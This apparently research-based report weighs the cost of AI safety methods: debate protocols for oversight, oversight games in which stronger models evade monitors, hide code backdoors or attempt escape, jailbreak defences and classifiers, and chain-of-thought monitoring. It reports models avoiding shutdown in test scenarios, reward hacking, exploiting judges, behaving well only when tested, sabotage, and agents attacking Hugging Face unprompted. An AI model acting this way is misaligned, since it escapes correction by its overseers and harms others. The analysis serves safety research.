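The main American agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that discussing perplexity could further the accord's goal of common safety standards, but the companies have not agreed on a common limit.

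The United States and China have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These measures may help the two governments build trust and respond to accidents, but they don't require either country to slow down. Neither country has accepted outside inspection of its laboratories.

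Amodei proposed a waiting period and a power for regulators to block training, but no US federal law provides for either. The Congress elected in November may try to change this. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. A bill would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

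Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably meet the first threshold but expects the second to be very difficult to meet at present levels of concern. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before they train more powerful ones. Public opinion may help, since four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if those rules slow development. For now, each company decides for itself whether to delay, as Anthropic did when it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

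## Whether debate can make checking robust at an affordable cost

How long a company needs to delay a training run for safety work depends on whether strong guarantees require a lot of resources. Researchers have studied this question mathematically for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides. They have proved that the judge's work can stay small even when the argument is enormous, but the proofs are less reassuring about how much the debaters have to compute.

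### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described debate as a game. Two debaters see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each debater for winning.

In an example from "AI safety via debate", the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point but can assess Bob's reply. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, a debater does best by giving the right answer at the start, because a good opponent will expose a wrong one.

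Each debater picks the reply that would most damage the other's case, so the debate follows one path through the possible arguments instead of covering them all. Counting prime numbers shows why one path can be enough. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can test a single number but not a million. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. Doubling the range would add only one round.

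In the formal version of debate, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks proposed answers is limited to problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues also expected debate to add no overhead after training, since the trained model could answer without debating. Like iterated amplification, debate was supposed to have a development tax but no performance tax.

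The theorem, however, assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. To know which of Alice's counts is wrong, Bob has to count the primes himself. The fastest method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the range. For a range up to a 100-digit number, that is about 10⁵⁰ steps, more than any computer could carry out.

### Errors that neither debater can find

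In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob has reached the right answer another way, so he knows there is an error, but neither of them knows where it is. The debate halves the argument ten times, and each time Bob has to guess which half contains the error. He will reach the wrong step in about one debate out of 1,024. In the others, the judge checks a correct step and Alice wins.

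If the judge distrusted any long argument whenever the opponent insisted that it must contain an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat every long, honest argument by saying the same thing. Barnes and Christiano found no general way to tell the two cases apart. Their example is RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. A quick test proves that it has prime factors, but a dishonest debater can claim that it has none below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of these claims must be false, but if an opponent could always say which, they could factor the number. A judge might see through this trick by learning that factoring is hard, but there was no such clue in the physics arguments.

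A dishonest debater can construct such an argument without knowing where the error is. Suppose Alice's answer is wrong, and she supports it with ten sub-claims that each have about an even chance of being true. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. Her argument almost certainly contains a false premise, even though each premise looks reasonable.

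Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws. The argument would therefore have to be small compared with the computation used in training, or its conclusion would have to hold unless many of its steps were wrong. If a developer has enough compute to check all 1,024 steps, the debaters can write out the whole argument for a model to read, and debate would then save much less work. They thought the same limit might apply to iterated amplification, which also divides long arguments into pieces.

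### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded by requiring Alice to write out every step. One of their examples is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice records why she included or excluded each study, Bob reads the record and points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

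This defeats the 1,024-step trick because Bob can now check every step himself, which takes a model little computation. If a task takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs computation proportional to *T* log *T*, only somewhat more than doing the task. The dishonest debater can't gain an advantage even with unlimited computing. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

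People don't always agree about whether a study is flawed, so Alice states a probability, for example that 75% of raters would call it flawed. If Bob objects, raters settle the dispute. Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long task. The proof therefore assumes that if each probability is off by at most ε, the probability of the final answer is off by at most *K*ε. The number of human judgements grows with *K*².

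The number of human judgements required doesn't grow with the task, but it can still be very large. With *K* = 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than a practical system would need, but the theorem does not show that a small number would be enough.

The more restrictive assumption is that the honest debater can produce an argument that people could check line by line with enough patience. There may be no such argument for some knowledge, such as that of the French translator in Wei Dai's example.

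Writing everything out also takes more computation after training. In the 2023 version, the debate continues when people use the model, but without human judges, and the system accepts Alice's answer unless Bob finds a flaw. If a full justification takes 50 times as much computation as the answer alone, the system needs at least 50 times as much as a rival that skips the justification.

Later work has further reduced how much the judge must do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a debate that the judge must read. For a yes-or-no question that a circuit of *s* logical operations can answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations. But this result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it limits the judge's time and not the amount of computing. *How to Avoid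 Debate* (2026) studies efficient protocols with a single prover, which would remove the need for a second debater.

### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate that avoids writing out the whole argument and no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, gaining points only if she is right. She divides the chosen sub-claim in the same way, and the process continues until a person judges the last one.

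Suppose one of Alice's eight sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a one-in-eight chance of being false. The sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/8 and her reward is small. If she hides the error again in the next round, his estimate will be off by at most 1/64. Bob lost the original game because he couldn't find the false sub-claim, but in this version Alice can't gain unless she can find an error in Bob's estimates.

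The same rule makes some honest arguments fail. If all eight sub-claims are true but Bob gives each an independent 10% chance of being false, his estimates imply only a 43% chance that all eight hold. Each estimate is nearly right, so Alice gains little by challenging any of them. To win, she needs an argument whose conclusion remains likely even when each sub-claim is slightly doubtful. Formally, if each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where a lower ρ means a more stable argument. The value of ρ is 8 when the conclusion needs all eight sub-claims, and about 4 when it rests on what most studies found and two thirds of them agree, however many studies there are.

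If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. This makes the system less useful but no easier to deceive, so the developer gives up performance rather than safety. Mathematical proofs are an example of unstable arguments, since one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check the mathematical parts and debate could handle the rest.

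A stable argument can greatly reduce the amount of training needed. Nine sub-claims at each of five levels make 59,049 pieces, so an opponent who picks at random would find a single hidden error about once in 59,049 debates. With ρ = 4, it would take on the order of 4⁵ = 1,024 debates. But the proof's limit on the estimator's work in each debate includes the factor *q* · 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims per level. This factor is 128 for two sub-claims and 1.2 billion for nine. A trained model might need far less work, but the proof guarantees an overall reduction only for much longer arguments.

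The guarantee also has to hold up against rare failures. For the theorem to guarantee that a prover is right on more than 1 − 5ε of questions, she must have a stable argument, and know the answer to every sub-question, on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of inputs, where *d* is the number of levels. With five levels, ρ = 4 and ε = 1%, each condition may fail on only about two inputs in a million. The theorem then guarantees 95% accuracy, which is far short of one failure in ten million requests. This accuracy is an average over ordinary questions, so the guarantee does not protect against an attacker who chooses the question.

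The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to build one. The construction requires the correct answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar estimator. The theory is also still changing. A July 2026 version corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

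| Type of debate | What the honest debater must compute | What the judge must do | Assumption behind the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No limit | Follow one path and settle the last dispute | Both debaters play perfectly |
| Doubly-efficient | Somewhat more than the full written argument | Check one disputed step, with a number of judgements that doesn't grow with the task | People could check the whole argument, and small errors in judgement don't add up |
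| Prover-estimator | The prover answers every sub-question; the estimator needs more computation than the prover | Judge the last sub-claim | The prover has a stable argument |

### Oversight of much stronger systems

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a real judge copes with a stronger debater, which theorems about perfect judges can't show. It used four games between language models, in which a Guard tries to stop a usually stronger opponent, the Houdini. In Mafia, villagers look for a killer among them. In Debate, the Guard is a judge who must choose the correct side. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program that the Guard inspects. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company and a monitor tries to stop it.

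The team rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A Guard with rating *G* beats a Houdini with rating *H* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

so a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. Each model received separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini. The team compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

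It then calculated how well a trusted model could oversee one that is 400 points stronger in general ability. Oversight may happen in stages, where the trusted model oversees a slightly stronger model, which then oversees the next, and every stage has to succeed. With the best number of stages, the estimated success rate was 9.4% for Wargames, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for Debate.

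Debate's large lead over the others comes partly from its baseline, since a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. At this gap, the judge therefore provides hardly any oversight. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, the stronger attackers gained more than the defenders did, mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

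These rates would be dangerously low for a check that a developer has to repeat. If oversight fails with probability *p* each time, and one failure is enough to lose control permanently, the number of checks before the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

This gives fewer than seven checks when *p* is 10%, and 693 when it is 0.1%. At one check a week, 693 checks take about 13 years. Making the period about a hundred times longer therefore requires *p* to be a hundred times smaller, and the four games don't show how much computation that would take.

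The games don't measure the risk of losing control of a real system. The researchers told the models to misbehave, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and an AI that describes an escape may be unable to carry one out. The models are also old. But the results show that small steps alone don't make oversight in stages reliable.

### New experiments

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used debaters closer to today's frontier models. One model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticized the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with letting the first model defend its answer unopposed.

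Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer wrong answers, which matters in training because a model learns from whatever the judge accepts. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

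Rebuttals added nothing measurable in their experiments, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. This is their most useful result for estimating how much computation debate needs. Suppose that writing answers takes a third of a project's training computation, as in the example of three checks per answer, and that each speech takes as much computation as an answer. Not counting the judge, the full format of four speeches raises the total to 2.33x (2/3 + 5 × 1/3), while one critique raises it only modestly, to 1.33x. However, the judge could see the whole problem and nobody had trained the debaters to deceive it, whereas the long exchanges in the theory are meant for arguments too large to read and for opponents who hide their errors.

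*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both human and AI judges, with 507 human participants across its experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser arguing for one answer made no significant difference. Accuracy reached 65.3% when groups of people judged and the researchers weighted their votes.

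The improvement is real, but the final accuracy is poor, since guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time. AI judges would be much cheaper, but their results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. A developer that replaces people with weaker models to save money may therefore lose the accuracy that debate was meant to provide.

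Neither experiment trained the debaters, though debate is supposed to help through training. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did train them. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

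### What the theory settles about cost

The proofs weaken one reason to expect safety to be slow, Yudkowsky's point about waiting for human approval. In debate, people need to settle only the last point in dispute. The debaters do the rest through computation, which a developer can speed up with more chips.

An honest debater needs a manageable amount of computation only where people could check a written argument or where a conclusion rests on plenty of independent evidence. This supports the search for alignment methods that add little overhead. For conclusions that rest on expert intuition or long chains of delicate reasoning, a developer would have to reject many correct answers, search much larger arguments or trust the model without a proof. In those cases, the developer might still need a lead over competitors or a common slowdown, and the theorems don't show how much of AI's valuable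 work falls into this category.

To test whether debate can make checking robust without using too much computation, researchers could train one debater to hide its errors and measure how much more computation the other needs to find them as arguments get longer. They would have to measure rare failures as well as average accuracy.

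## What robustness costs in present language models

Researchers have measured how much several safety methods increase computation or reduce performance in working language models, but the effects of using debate on real work are still uncertain. The least demanding methods add about 1% to the computation, while one lowers a model's reasoning accuracy by about 15 percentage points. These results are hard to compare because each study uses its own baseline and definition of robustness. Most of the studies deal with jailbreaks, and few consider models whose own aims are wrong.

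### A cheap result in 2022

An early measurement suggested that alignment added very little to the cost of a model. In 2022, OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with less than 2% of the computation it had used to train GPT-3. Leike's estimate of 5–20% for InstructGPT covered staff and data as well as computing, which was a much smaller item. People who compared answers preferred a small InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A developer could therefore have sold a better product that cost much less to run.

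But the comparison measured average behaviour. Raters picked their preferred answers to ordinary requests, so their choices gave little information about rare failures and none about requests written to make the model fail. Developers later trained most leading models on human ratings, yet Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) noted in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that people had found jailbreaks for all of them.

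Training on human ratings can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues, who found that models became worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering after this training. Merging models' parameters worked best of the remedies they tested, but a slight loss in performance remained.

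### Why adversarial training is expensive

Adversarial training aims at robustness directly. The developer searches for inputs on which a model fails and trains the model on them. In ordinary training, the developer adjusts a model *f* to reduce its average loss, a measure of its error on inputs *x* with correct answers *y*. In adversarial training, the developer instead reduces the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

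average over (*x*, *y*) of max over *t* in *T* of Loss(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*).

Here *T* is the set of changes that an attacker could make to the input without changing the correct answer.

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into finding the worst change to an input. A typical search works out which small change would increase the loss most, makes that change, and repeats the calculation from the new input. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update. The developer still has to do the update after the search, so adversarial training with *k* steps takes about *k* + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or about 11 times as much with ten steps.

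Adversarial training adds less to a project's total computation if the developer uses it only in a late stage. If that stage would otherwise take a share *a* of the computation, *k* search steps multiply the total by 1 + *ak*. For a stage as small as InstructGPT's, with *a* = 2%, ten search steps raise the total to 1.2x. Searches over text often need more steps, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as the colour of a pixel can. With 100 steps, the total would be 3x.

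The developer also has to know which changes belong in *T*, which Zaremba and colleagues consider a more fundamental problem than the expense. Nobody can list every way of rewording a request, so developers train models against the attacks they know, and attackers then find others.

Robustness can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tsipras and colleagues explained why in a 2018 paper on image models. In their example, one feature of an image gives the right answer 95% of the time, and an attacker can't alter it. Many weaker features together give the right answer almost always, but an attacker can reverse them all with tiny changes. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, whether or not anyone attacks it. To do better on ordinary images, it has to use the weak features, which makes it vulnerable. If the strong feature is right with probability *p*, a model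 with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

δ*p*/(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 95%, a model that is right on 99% of ordinary images can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones. In this example, a developer gives up at least four percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images to get a robust model.

Image models are still much less accurate under attack, even after very large amounts of adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 model, trained on about five billion examples, that correctly classified 83.9% of ordinary images but only 71% of images that an attacker had slightly altered. In the same year, Bartoldson and colleagues measured how the robustness of image models grows with computation and predicted that it would level off at about 90%. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) cites this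 work and a similar study as evidence that scale alone isn't a full solution, at least for images.

### Adversarial training on language models

Howe and colleagues tested language models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters on tasks such as recognizing spam. In each round of adversarial training, they made 200 new attacks on the current model and trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the share of successful attacks from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, so these models didn't show the drop in accuracy seen in image models.

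Adversarial training on the spam task also took little computation. An amount equal to 0.001% of pretraining cut the success rate of an attack of fixed strength from 50% to under 10%. But a spam filter only has to choose between two answers on one narrow task, while a general assistant has to recognize harmful requests on every subject. If attacks on the assistant succeeded even 5% of the time, an attacker would get through after about 20 attempts.

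Attackers also gained more from extra computation than defenders did. Let *D* be the computation spent on adversarial training and *A* the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. For each model size, Howe and colleagues found roughly that

*A* ∝ *D*^*s*, with *s* < 1.

If *s* were 1/2, a developer would have to use 100 times as much computation to make attacks require ten times as much. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continued. Defenders would need larger models, though, and these took more computation than small ones to reach a given level of robustness, even though they needed fewer training examples.

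Protection against one attack didn't always extend to others. Models trained against a strong attack also resisted a weaker one, and the larger models resisted a slightly altered version of the strong attack fairly well. But no model reliably resisted a version that differed more. This supports Zaremba and colleagues' point that a developer has to know the attack in advance.

Without adversarial training, making a model larger mainly increases the computation an attack needs. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured the computation needed to break through the safeguards of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. Breaking through those of the larger models took 20 times as much with one kind of attack and 2.8 times as much with another, but a similar share of attacks succeeded at every size. A larger model may therefore stop casual attackers but not a well-funded one.

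### Spending computation on each answer

Developers can also use the extra computation when the model answers a request. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by letting two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer, and did no adversarial training for these tests. Some of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer, such as a sum with misleading text next to it or a factual question about a web page that an attacker had altered. On these, the share of successful attacks usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned more.

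Human attackers produced a more modest result. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11 attempts for each success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest, which is still far from robust. The team also tried each successful prompt at the other levels. These prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level, 21% at the third and 19% at the highest, so most of the improvement came by the third level.

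More reasoning made little difference when the rules were vague. At every level of reasoning, attackers usually needed only a few attempts to find a request whose answer didn't clearly break the rules. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, perhaps because the model got stuck in unproductive loops. Testers also found that an attacker could sometimes get a model to reason less, which made it easier to fool.

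Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that longer reasoning makes smaller open models more robust, but only when attackers can't see the reasoning. When attackers could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, for example because of adversarial training. A developer therefore probably can't make up for skipping expensive training by having the model reason longer.

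Unlike most safety methods, longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers. Rivals already pay for it to increase capability, so a developer falls behind only if safety requires more reasoning than customers want to pay for. Zaremba and colleagues suggest reserving the longest reasoning for high-stakes requests. If 5% of requests received ten times the usual computation, average computation per request would rise to 1.45 times the usual amount (0.95 + 0.05 × 10).

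### Whether engineering can lower the price

Anthropic has measured several versions of the same defence, which provides the clearest evidence on whether engineering can make models robust with less loss of competitiveness. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models, called classifiers, that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. They added 23.7% to the computation an unguarded model uses for each answer. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points.

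A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this older design with three new ones. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one method worked on more than five of the questions.

| Design | Computation compared with the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
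|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, which checks requests and answers separately | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with the request | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Reading each answer together with its request halved the rate of vulnerabilities but took 50% more compute. The next two designs cut this higher compute use by a factor of about 40, with no apparent loss of robustness. If the older design still added 23.7% to the compute needed for an answer, the final one would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the classifiers guarded different models.

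Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. If the first check costs *c*₁, the second costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of exchanges goes on to the second check, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *ec*₂.

In the final design, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model already produces as it writes. For each token, a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 operations, while a small separate classifier takes about eight billion, so *c*₁ is almost zero. During a month of real traffic, the probe passed only about 5.5% of exchanges on to the more compute-intensive classifier.

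The probe also improved robustness. On a fixed set of past attacks, a classifier combined with the probe stopped more attacks than the same classifier alone. Repeated checks add little when they all miss the same cases, as in majority voting among copies of one model. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers.

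Some of the saving came from general progress in AI. A newer model and better software cut the cost of running the larger classifier by about two-thirds, not counting any gain from checking in stages. A developer can expect more savings like this, although its rivals will get them too.

When Cunningham and colleagues ran the older design themselves, it refused 0.073% of ordinary requests. The final design refused 0.05%, about a third fewer, and the other two new designs refused fewer still. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the older design in 2025, but the new designs can't account for most of that drop, because the older design refused only 0.073% in their own run.

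The evidence on robustness is also weaker than the table suggests. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 on the final design. At the older rate, they would have expected about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three new designs together provide better evidence. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on them, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. Even this comparison isn't exact, because the team changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

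No tester found a single method that made the final design answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Experts outside the reward programme found methods that worked broadly against the third design, but they needed automated tools and much effort. Successful attacks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks on earlier classifiers reduced a model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

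Engineering has therefore greatly reduced how much one kind of robustness hurts competitiveness, and has probably improved that robustness too. This worked on a narrow problem, where the developer could list the forbidden subjects and generate unlimited examples of them.

### Losses in reasoning ability

Guarding a model from outside leaves its abilities alone, but safety training changes the model itself. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on a reasoning model as the drop from its reasoning performance before safety training, J(θ₀), to its performance afterwards, J(θ):

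tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)).

A model that scores 70% before the training and 55% afterwards pays 15 points. One that improves pays nothing.

*Safety Tax* (2025) studied models that had become less safe when trained to reason, and trained them further on safety examples. Harmful answers became less common, but with one set of examples, accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 15.16 points for one model and 14.64 for another. The researchers also tried examples written by a model related to the first, which they thought might do less damage. For the first model, however, these examples also removed less of the harmful behaviour.

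A company that sells its models on their ability to reason would find a loss this large hard to accept. The loss may come more from a crude method than from an unavoidable trade-off, since the researchers added safety only after the reasoning training was complete. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several attempts to reduce the loss, including freezing the parameters most important to reasoning while training for safety, and using safety examples with shorter reasoning. *SAVeR²* proposes training on moderately difficult examples and rewarding verifiable results. The 2025 survey found that earlier remedies reduced the loss but didn't remove it.

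### Adding alignment to pretraining

A developer can also try to influence a model's aims before safety training begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and changed only what the training text contained about AI. For one model, they added documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and act as their developers would want. These documents made up about 1% of the text.

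The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the model with the added documents 9%. On scenarios that the documents hadn't covered, the rates were 40% and 6%. The difference lasted through later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents.

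The extra text added about 1% to the training computation, not counting what other models used to write it. Average scores on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45%, and scores on two of the reasoning tests fell by 11 points. The team lacked the resources to train each model several times, so some of these drops may be due to chance.

Adding a tenth as many documents, all in the last 1% of pretraining, worked almost as well. The average test score fell by only two points. After later training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen the documents throughout pretraining. A developer could therefore train an existing model on alignment documents without repeating its pretraining.

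These drawbacks are minor, but the gain in robustness is modest. The model still picks the worse of two described actions in 9% of scenarios. The models were also too weak to carry out long tasks, and the team didn't test the reinforcement learning that companies now use to teach reasoning. The added documents didn't prevent a known failure in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely.

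### Paying for reasoning that people can monitor

Some developers may accept a less efficient model because they can follow its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitors detect misbehaviour much better when they read a model's chain of thought than when they see only its actions and answers. Models that reason for longer are also easier to monitor. A developer can therefore make monitoring easier by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model needs more computation to reach about the same ability, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax.

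OpenAI gave no single figure for the tax. It trained each model only once and didn't count the extra time users would wait. It expects that developers may need to accept the tax as models improve and take on more serious work. A competitor could avoid the tax and offer faster answers, and its customers would have no obvious reason to object.

Asking follow-up questions may cost less. OpenAI found that monitors get more information if they also read a model's reasoning about a follow-up question on its behaviour. A developer could save money by asking these questions only in suspicious cases, which is similar to how Anthropic's two-stage classifiers save money.

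### Misuse and alignment

The table compares the main measurements. Its newest commercial model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the trade-off may be different for the most capable models of late 2026.

| Method | Compared with | Measured gain | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings (InstructGPT) | GPT-3 | People preferred the answers | Less than 2% more training computation |
| Adversarial training (Howe and colleagues) | The same spam filter without it | Attack success fell from 50% to under 10% | 0.001% of pretraining computation |
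| Longer reasoning (Zaremba and colleagues) | o1-preview at its lowest level | 22.6 attempts per successful attack, up from 11 | More computation for every answer |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | An unguarded model | Resistance to many kinds of jailbreak | 23.7% more computation per answer; 0.38 points more refusals |
| Probe and classifier (Cunningham and colleagues) | The older classifiers | 0.5 high-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts, down from 1.9 | 3.5% of the older classifiers' computation |
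| Safety training (*Safety Tax*) | The same reasoning models before it | Fewer harmful answers | About 15 points of reasoning accuracy |
| Alignment pretraining (Tice and colleagues) | The same model without the added documents | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% | About 1% more training text; 2–4 points on standard tests |
| Smaller model with longer reasoning (OpenAI) | A larger model with shorter reasoning | Misbehaviour is easier to detect | More computation per answer and a slight loss of ability |

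The methods with the best evidence of robustness protect against misuse, in which a person tries to get forbidden help from a model. Alignment concerns what the model itself tries to do. A model that is perfectly aligned in Christiano's sense, because it tries to do what its user wants, could still help that user make a weapon, while a misaligned model could refuse every question about weapons and sabotage its developer's code. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, no user had asked them to, so a filter for dangerous requests would not have prevented the attack.

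Misuse is also easier to test for than misalignment. Testers know which answers they are trying to get, and they can count how many attempts it takes. A misaligned model might behave well whenever it suspects a test, and people may not recognize the harm in what it does, so a bounty program can't measure how often it fails per 100,000 attempts.

Anthropic's engineering could still save compute in detecting sabotage. A developer could train a probe to look for signs of sabotage in an agent's work and send suspicious cases to a monitor that uses more compute. This would probably add about as much compute as Anthropic's system does. The developer would need realistic examples of sabotage to train the probe, which are much harder to produce than questions about weapons. The monitor might also be weaker than the agent it watches, and in the oversight games that Engels and colleagues ran, monitors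 usually failed against a much stronger model.

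## How long leads are and how fast a costly method uses them up

Whether a developer can adopt an alignment method without losing its lead depends on the length of that lead and how many months the method adds to development. Current estimates put the leading American AI companies a few months apart and six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Under simple assumptions, a method that requires about twice the usual computation would use up a three-month lead.

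### What the published gaps measure

Amodei gave both estimates in his essay of 30 November, as gaps that are seldom exceeded. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he used them to explain why a six-week delay at Anthropic was "substantial". Like any developer, he has to guess at what his rivals haven't released. He has a reason to understate leads, because short ones make Anthropic's delay look like a bigger sacrifice. He also has a reason to overstate the lead over China, because a long one supports his argument that the United States has time to slow down.

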